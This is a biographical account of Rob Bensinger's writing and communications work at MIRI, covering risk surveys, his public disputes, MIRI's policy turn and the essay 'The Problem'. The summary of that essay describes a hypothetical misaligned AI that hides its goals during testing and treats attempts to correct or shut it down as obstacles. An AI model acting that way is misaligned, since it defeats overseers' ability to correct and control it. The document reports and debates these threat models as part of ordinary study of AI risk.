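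Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reported on a similar group a week or so later. They had asked 135 researchers in August 2020 and heard from 75. Their median for an existential catastrophe caused by AI was 10 percent, well below Bensinger's figures, although they hadn't restricted the question to particular causes. The two surveys defined catastrophe differently, so neither median is a good measure of what the field believed even then. Researchers have since moved on to asking why people disagree, as Field (2025) did in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

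By the end of 2023, Bensinger was more concerned about how people argued on X. In *AI Views Snapshots* (2023), he complained that discussions of AI risk there tended to be about whether someone belonged to the right tribe and whether they were a "doomer." He wanted people to share what they believed instead.

He had already written about how to argue well. In July 2022 he published a post titled *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*. People pass an ITT, or Ideological Turing Test, if they can state an opponent's view so well that the opponent's side would accept it. In February 2023 he published *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, his version of a list of rules by the writer Duncan Sabien. His first rule was to help create an environment where people form accurate beliefs. This meant trying not to win arguments with what he called symmetric weapons,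 which work about as well for someone who is wrong as for someone who is right.

A critic responded with *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"*. Engineers build different motors for different uses, but nobody calls any of them "physicist motors", because the laws of physics apply to them all. The critic thought the laws of reasoning likewise apply to every kind of conversation, so "rationalist discourse" isn't a separate kind. This is a stronger objection to the name than to the rules. Bensinger had presented the rules as his personal list and said he was partly curious to see where others disagreed.

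### Misreading Will MacAskill

In 2025 Bensinger was badly wrong about the views of Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism. MacAskill had posted a review on X of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book calling for a worldwide halt to the race to superintelligence. He was disappointed by the book's arguments and thought it skipped the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence, when people could use each generation of AI to help align the next. He considered the proposed halt extremely unlikely to happen, possibly harmful, and a distraction from more concrete work.

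In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger took MacAskill to be more or less calling on governments to sit back while companies raced to build superintelligence. He thought MacAskill's optimism depended on several things all being true, and he doubted that anyone could be more than 90 percent confident in all of them together, which left at least a 10 percent chance of ruin. He also defended the book against the charge that it dismissed current alignment research as irrelevant. He considered such research relevant but insufficient.

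Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Bensinger had put too much weight on one paragraph of the review. Bensinger answered that he had also relied on MacAskill's description of people and AIs aligning ever more capable systems, which sounded to him like a proposal to advance as fast as possible. But a person can want AI to improve in small steps without wanting those steps to come quickly. Bensinger added a note at the top of his post saying that Habryka thought he had misunderstood, and apologized in case he had. He later added another note saying that MacAskill had replied.

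MacAskill confirmed that Bensinger had misunderstood him. MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover between 1 and 40 percent, depending on whom one asked and what one meant, and had given 1 to 10 percent himself on a podcast. He supported government monitoring of computing power and wanted to slow the period when AI rapidly improves itself. His strategy was "everything and the kitchen sink," many measures that would each help a bit. He worried that the book would lead people to neglect the easier measures or give up. Bensinger was partly right on one point, since MacAskill leaned toward thinking that somewhat faster progress at that moment would be mildly good.

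MacAskill also admitted that he had worded his sentence about regulation poorly. Bensinger had written that he'd have felt dramatically better about the review if it had included a sentence on the value of having the option to slow AI down later. MacAskill repeated the sentence word for word and said he was very happy to endorse it. Bensinger then asked what might bring that option about, since they seemed to share that goal. They still disagreed about the book's main claim. MacAskill didn't see how anyone could be so confident that all current work would be insufficient, and a 10 percent chance of ruin was much lower than what the book argued for.

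Bensinger also published a private conversation about the mistake with Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher. Shlegeris had thought the description of MacAskill was "a ridiculous straw man" and at first suspected dishonesty. He asked how Bensinger had read MacAskill's statement that the risk of AI takeover was "enormously important." Bensinger said it hadn't stood out to him, and could have been a polite way to describe a risk of 1 in 10,000. He still associated MacAskill with older views. He thought MacAskill had been cagey, but agreed that he should have asked which of several positions MacAskill held before arguing with a guess, which would have been much closer to his own advice about the Ideological Turing Test.

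### The argument about candor in 2026

Bensinger had another dispute of this kind in 2026. After he said that effective altruists' overall effect was only about 55 percent likely to be positive, someone on X asked what they had done wrong about AI risk. He answered in a separate post, where readers couldn't see that context. He attacked views that he attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people," meaning people around the funder Open Philanthropy. He accused them of playing down their fears to gain influence, and of demanding proof that governments could coordinate while assuming that companies had alignment under control.

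The blogger Scott Alexander replied that these people had been open about the danger. Amodei, for instance, had given a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly." Alexander thought they simply disagreed with MIRI, which he accused of sabotaging other people's strategies. Bensinger answered that Amodei had given the number only when an interviewer asked, and that most people wouldn't know what it meant. He wanted to judge Anthropic by its average statement, giving more weight to its most visible ones. He also objected that Amodei had told lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" while expecting very powerful AI within years. These objections were consistent with his argument in 2022 that researchers kept quiet about AGI because they were afraid of sounding strange, and that everyone should be "way too blunt and candid."

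Shlegeris objected to Bensinger's account of Open Philanthropy. He said that its AI staff had spent years thinking through the dangers of superintelligence, and that people should put very little trust in what Bensinger says others believe. Bensinger apologized for sounding harsher than he had meant to and called his wording "needlessly confusing and sloppy." He accepted that many past and present staff had reasonable views, but he stood by his criticism of Anthropic. Shlegeris thought parts of the original description did fit Anthropic's leaders.

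## Communications work for MIRI and his present role

Besides editing and writing his own posts, Bensinger did routine writing to keep MIRI's supporters informed. In a 2015 newsletter, he introduced himself as "MIRI's Outreach Coordinator" and promised to keep readers updated on MIRI's activities and other relevant news. The same year he announced an FAQ page, which MIRI meant to expand as new questions came in. He also released a 67-page report by the researcher Katja Grace on the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which people sometimes cite as a case of scientists dealing with a danger in advance.

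### Results and grants on MIRI's blog

Around the end of 2016, Bensinger introduced two of MIRI's technical results, each with a sentence of his own followed by the researcher's abstract. He described Vanessa Kosoy's work as a framework for reasoning under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that one could in principle calculate but hasn't, such as a distant digit of pi. He called a paper by Andrew Critch "a new result in the theory of conflict resolution."

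Critch had considered two people with different goals and beliefs who share a machine. They want it to follow a policy such that no other policy would look better to one of them without looking worse to the other. Critch showed that the machine must then keep changing how much weight it gives each person's goals. After each observation, it multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person had assigned to that observation. If they start with equal weights, and one had assigned the observation 80 percent and the other 20 percent, the first person's weight is now four times the second's.

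Donors could tell from Bensinger's sentence why the paper might matter, but not what Critch had found. To learn that, they had to read an abstract that starts with existing algorithms for "multi-objective reinforcement learning."

Around 2019, Bensinger announced a two-year grant of $2,112,500 from Open Philanthropy and another of $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. He also reported that 348 donors had given just over $950,000 in MIRI's December fundraiser, an average of about $2,700 each. In other posts, he welcomed new staff and offered a guide for people outside MIRI who wanted to start working on alignment.

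### MIRI puts the public first

MIRI sent out no newsletters between July 2022 and April 2024. By the time it resumed them with the *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), Bourgon had moved from chief operating officer to chief executive, and MIRI had come to prioritize policy and public communication over research.

Bourgon explained the change in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's own research push had largely failed, and it thought the field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time to prevent human extinction. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had also impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. In a fall 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast for the time until AGI was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52.

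The other, more hopeful reason was that the public and policymakers had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs, and for a week his article was the most viewed page on TIME's website. Later that year, Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, which Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI still thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us," but it considered every other plan it knew of even less likely to work.

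MIRI's new goal was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it out of reckless hands. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch," the legal and technical means to stop development later.

Bourgon included a dissent from his colleague Lisa Thiergart, who thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work aimed at government advisers, regulators and the labs' decision makers, and she expected more from a scientific consensus than from regulation in the next one to three years.

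In May, MIRI (2024) announced in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that it would write mostly for policymakers, their advisers and the general public. Several people had told its communications manager to be more diplomatic. She declined because other organizations were already doing that and because she didn't think a watered-down message would lead to laws as drastic as MIRI wanted. Bensinger had been arguing for this kind of bluntness since 2022. The team planned to start with material that would stay useful for years: a new website, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to accompany the book.

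A critic of the communications strategy replied that MIRI wanted to shut down a whole field based on informal arguments that nobody could test. The critic put the chance of doom below 20 percent and complained that MIRI's researchers rarely made new predictions about what would happen before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky usually answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps toward them. One commenter defended this by noting that scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather two months ahead. Another answered that the same scientists also forecast the climate of 2040 and 2070. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can likewise say where it will appear beforehand. It seems fair to expect MIRI to name some things its theory rules out, though it doesn't have to predict every step.

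When MIRI published its June newsletter, a reader asked why it would stop sponsoring alignment research, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time. Someone replied that MIRI (2024) still sponsored some.

Bensinger's documented part in this is small. Bourgon thanked him and five other people for their thoughts on the January update, so he commented on the strategy, but the credit doesn't show that he helped devise it. Later in 2024, Bensinger also posted an update on LessWrong about the new strategy and the teams MIRI was setting up to carry it out. Bourgon had joined MIRI as a program management analyst, according to the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), in which he made MIRI's case.

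### The Problem

*The Problem*, an introduction to AI as an extinction threat, was one product of the new strategy. MIRI put it on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong on 5 August, with Bensinger first of six named authors. According to a footnote, Bensinger was the main writer, Mitchell Howe made major contributions throughout, and a colleague named William edited the text. Soares and Yudkowsky reviewed it, and Gretta Duleba oversaw the project. The "we" in it therefore refers to MIRI, though the lottery ticket example and the story of how fast AI overtook Go players also appear in Bensinger's 2023 essay on AGI ruin.

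The argument starts from the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. An AI can sometimes be given ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips, while the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow.

MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, meaning that it would keep pushing the world toward some outcome, with or without feelings or desires. Stockfish, the top chess program, keeps trying to win and changes its plans whenever an opponent gets in the way. Long projects in an unpredictable world need the same persistence, so an AI good at them will have it. If such an AI has the wrong goal, it will treat anyone who tries to correct that goal or switch the AI off as another obstacle.

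MIRI next argues that the AI's goals would very likely be wrong. It separates choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue (outer alignment) from getting any chosen goal into the system (inner alignment), and considers the second problem more fundamental. Training on behavior gives developers no way to install a particular goal or check that it is there. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition before junk food existed. Good behavior in tests doesn't show that an AI has the right goals, since it may be waiting for a chance to act on different ones.

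Fourth, a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal because people use resources and could build a rival, the same reasons Bensinger gave in his 2023 essay. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do. In one week they would do about 192 years of thinking, which MIRI rounds to 200.

In 2023, readers told Bensinger that no amount of intelligence can make physical experiments, such as an hour-long centrifuge run, go faster. *The Problem* answers this objection. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow such a nation down, but expects it to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run cheap simulations so that they need few expensive tests. This answer is good where the underlying science is well understood, but weaker where nobody knows enough to build the simulation.

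Finally, MIRI argues that governments can still prevent the catastrophe. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments don't respond aggressively soon. They want a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what is needed to build it. They think rules in the United States and a few allied countries wouldn't be enough, because a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. Their immediate priority is an "off switch", which would require governments to track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how. MIRI hopes this will also appeal to people who don't support a ban, since it would help with smaller accidents too.

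### The missing years

The longest argument on LessWrong was about a claim in *The Problem* that AI becomes far better than any human at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterward. A commenter named Ryan asked for a citation and said this had so far been false for chess, essay writing, coding and several other tasks. A more sympathetic reader worked through the examples and mostly agreed with Ryan. Chess programs took about 40 years to get from roughly human level to far beyond it, and Go programs took about eight years from 2009. The reader suggested saying instead that once AI is any match for professionals, people usually can't compete for more than a handful of years.

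That small change would greatly affect the argument. If AIs about as capable as people exist for several years before superintelligence, everyone will be able to see that AI is a huge deal. Researchers could study those AIs for signs of misalignment and use them to work on alignment. One critic thought a three-year window would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

Shlegeris, who also criticized Bensinger's accounts of other people's views, argued that *The Problem* would be missing a step even if MIRI was right that a couple of extra years wouldn't save anyone, because many thoughtful readers disagree with MIRI on that point. The essay's editor replied that it was a brief opening argument for newcomers, who mostly have other objections. The editor was about 70 percent confident that most of the essay's points also hold if progress is slow, but hadn't checked for this while editing.

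Another defender compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However much its keepers learn while it is small, and however fast or slowly it grows, they have to be right about the adult the first time it is strong enough to burn the city down. Shlegeris agreed that nobody can remove all the risk from that step. But he pointed out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, and asked which differences between the small dragon and the large one would make the lessons fail. He was right to ask, because the comparison shows only that there is a dangerous step, and MIRI's 90 percent depends on people probably failing it.

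The blogger Bayesian Investor raised a different objection to the policy conclusion in *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025). He strongly supported the off switch but not a long halt, which he thought might drive development onto a black market and make it faster and less careful once it resumed. He was about 70 percent confident that researchers already had the basic ideas needed for alignment. He also expected a halt to get easier as AI approached human level, because voters and politicians would stop thinking of AI as hype. He had planned to conclude that he mostly agreed with MIRI's policy advice, but by the end he thought the drawbacks of the two approaches differed so much that he wasn't sure whether to treat MIRI as an ally.

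### The book of 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. They are its only authors, and MIRI had told readers of *The Problem* that it was written independently of the book and wasn't a preview. Bensinger's documented role was in publicity. In mid-2025 he posted a MIRI newsletter on LessWrong, headed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that asked people to preorder the book. Buyers were invited to two online events with Yudkowsky and Soares, and designers could enter a competition to make advertisements. After publication he defended the book against MacAskill.

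MIRI (2025) reported in its December fundraising appeal that the book had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. By then MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and the communications team had recently focused mainly on the book. The communications team was hiring again that month, and by March 2026 it had grown from five people to thirteen.

With more writers, MIRI also began to mark some work as personal. It now publishes a series of single-author pieces, with a notice that the writers don't claim to speak for all of MIRI. Bensinger had put similar notes on his own posts for years. Harlan Stewart, another member of the team, signed newsletter 124 in December 2025, so the newsletter was no longer one person's job. Longterm Wiki's *MIRI Blog (Machine Intelligence Research Institute)* has a saved copy of the blog's front page from March 2026, which credits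 newsletter 125 jointly to Bensinger and Alana Horowitz Friedman.

### The AI Doc and StopWatch

In newsletter 125, MIRI (2026) asked readers to buy tickets for *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary about AI that opened on 26 March. It ranked the film with the book as a way of alerting policymakers and the public. Bensinger also posted the appeal on LessWrong, where he attributed this judgment to "MIRI staff I've spoken with" instead of using the newsletter's "we generally believe." He seems to have been careful about whose opinion he was reporting, even in a promotional post.

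He and Horowitz Friedman also signed newsletter 126 in June. The filmmakers had told MIRI that they sold around 80,000 tickets in the first ten days, more than an average documentary sells in its whole run. MIRI didn't think this was enough and asked readers to recommend the film now that it was streaming. Two MIRI staff members had given interviews for the film, but MIRI had no other part in making it. MIRI also wrote a Q&A page on points it wished the film had explained in more detail.

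The newsletter opened with the launch of AI StopWatch, a channel for AI news and commentary seven days a week, with a daily digest and a podcast version. It covers extinction as well as jobs, robots, privacy and low-quality AI content. MIRI hopes that people who come for the other subjects will be more willing to hear about the long-term risks. MIRI credits StopWatch to its "writers and analysts" as a group, so Bensinger's signature on the announcement doesn't show that he writes for the channel.

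Newsletter 126 also shows how far MIRI had moved toward policy. Its governance team had drafted a sample treaty for a global halt and compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. The team found that only a halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. In an op-ed in The Hill, MIRI had also asked the US government to lead in coordinating such a halt.

Other people signed MIRI's more prominent pieces that fall. Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary on 16 September with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* and gave away 1,000 electronic copies. Aaron Scher wrote a statement about the extinction threat, and Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed it on behalf of MIRI.

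In November, MIRI and a partner called Don't Panic launched an advertising campaign against superintelligence, with plans to show its video in cinemas. rcc (2026) complained on LessWrong, in *rcc's Shortform*, that the video never defined superintelligence or explained why it would kill anyone. Another commenter thought it was fine, since plenty of people already distrust AI companies.

In June 2026, Bensinger described his job on his LessWrong account as "Communications @ MIRI." That month, MIRI's staff page described him as helping to communicate "background information and updates" about its research and strategy.
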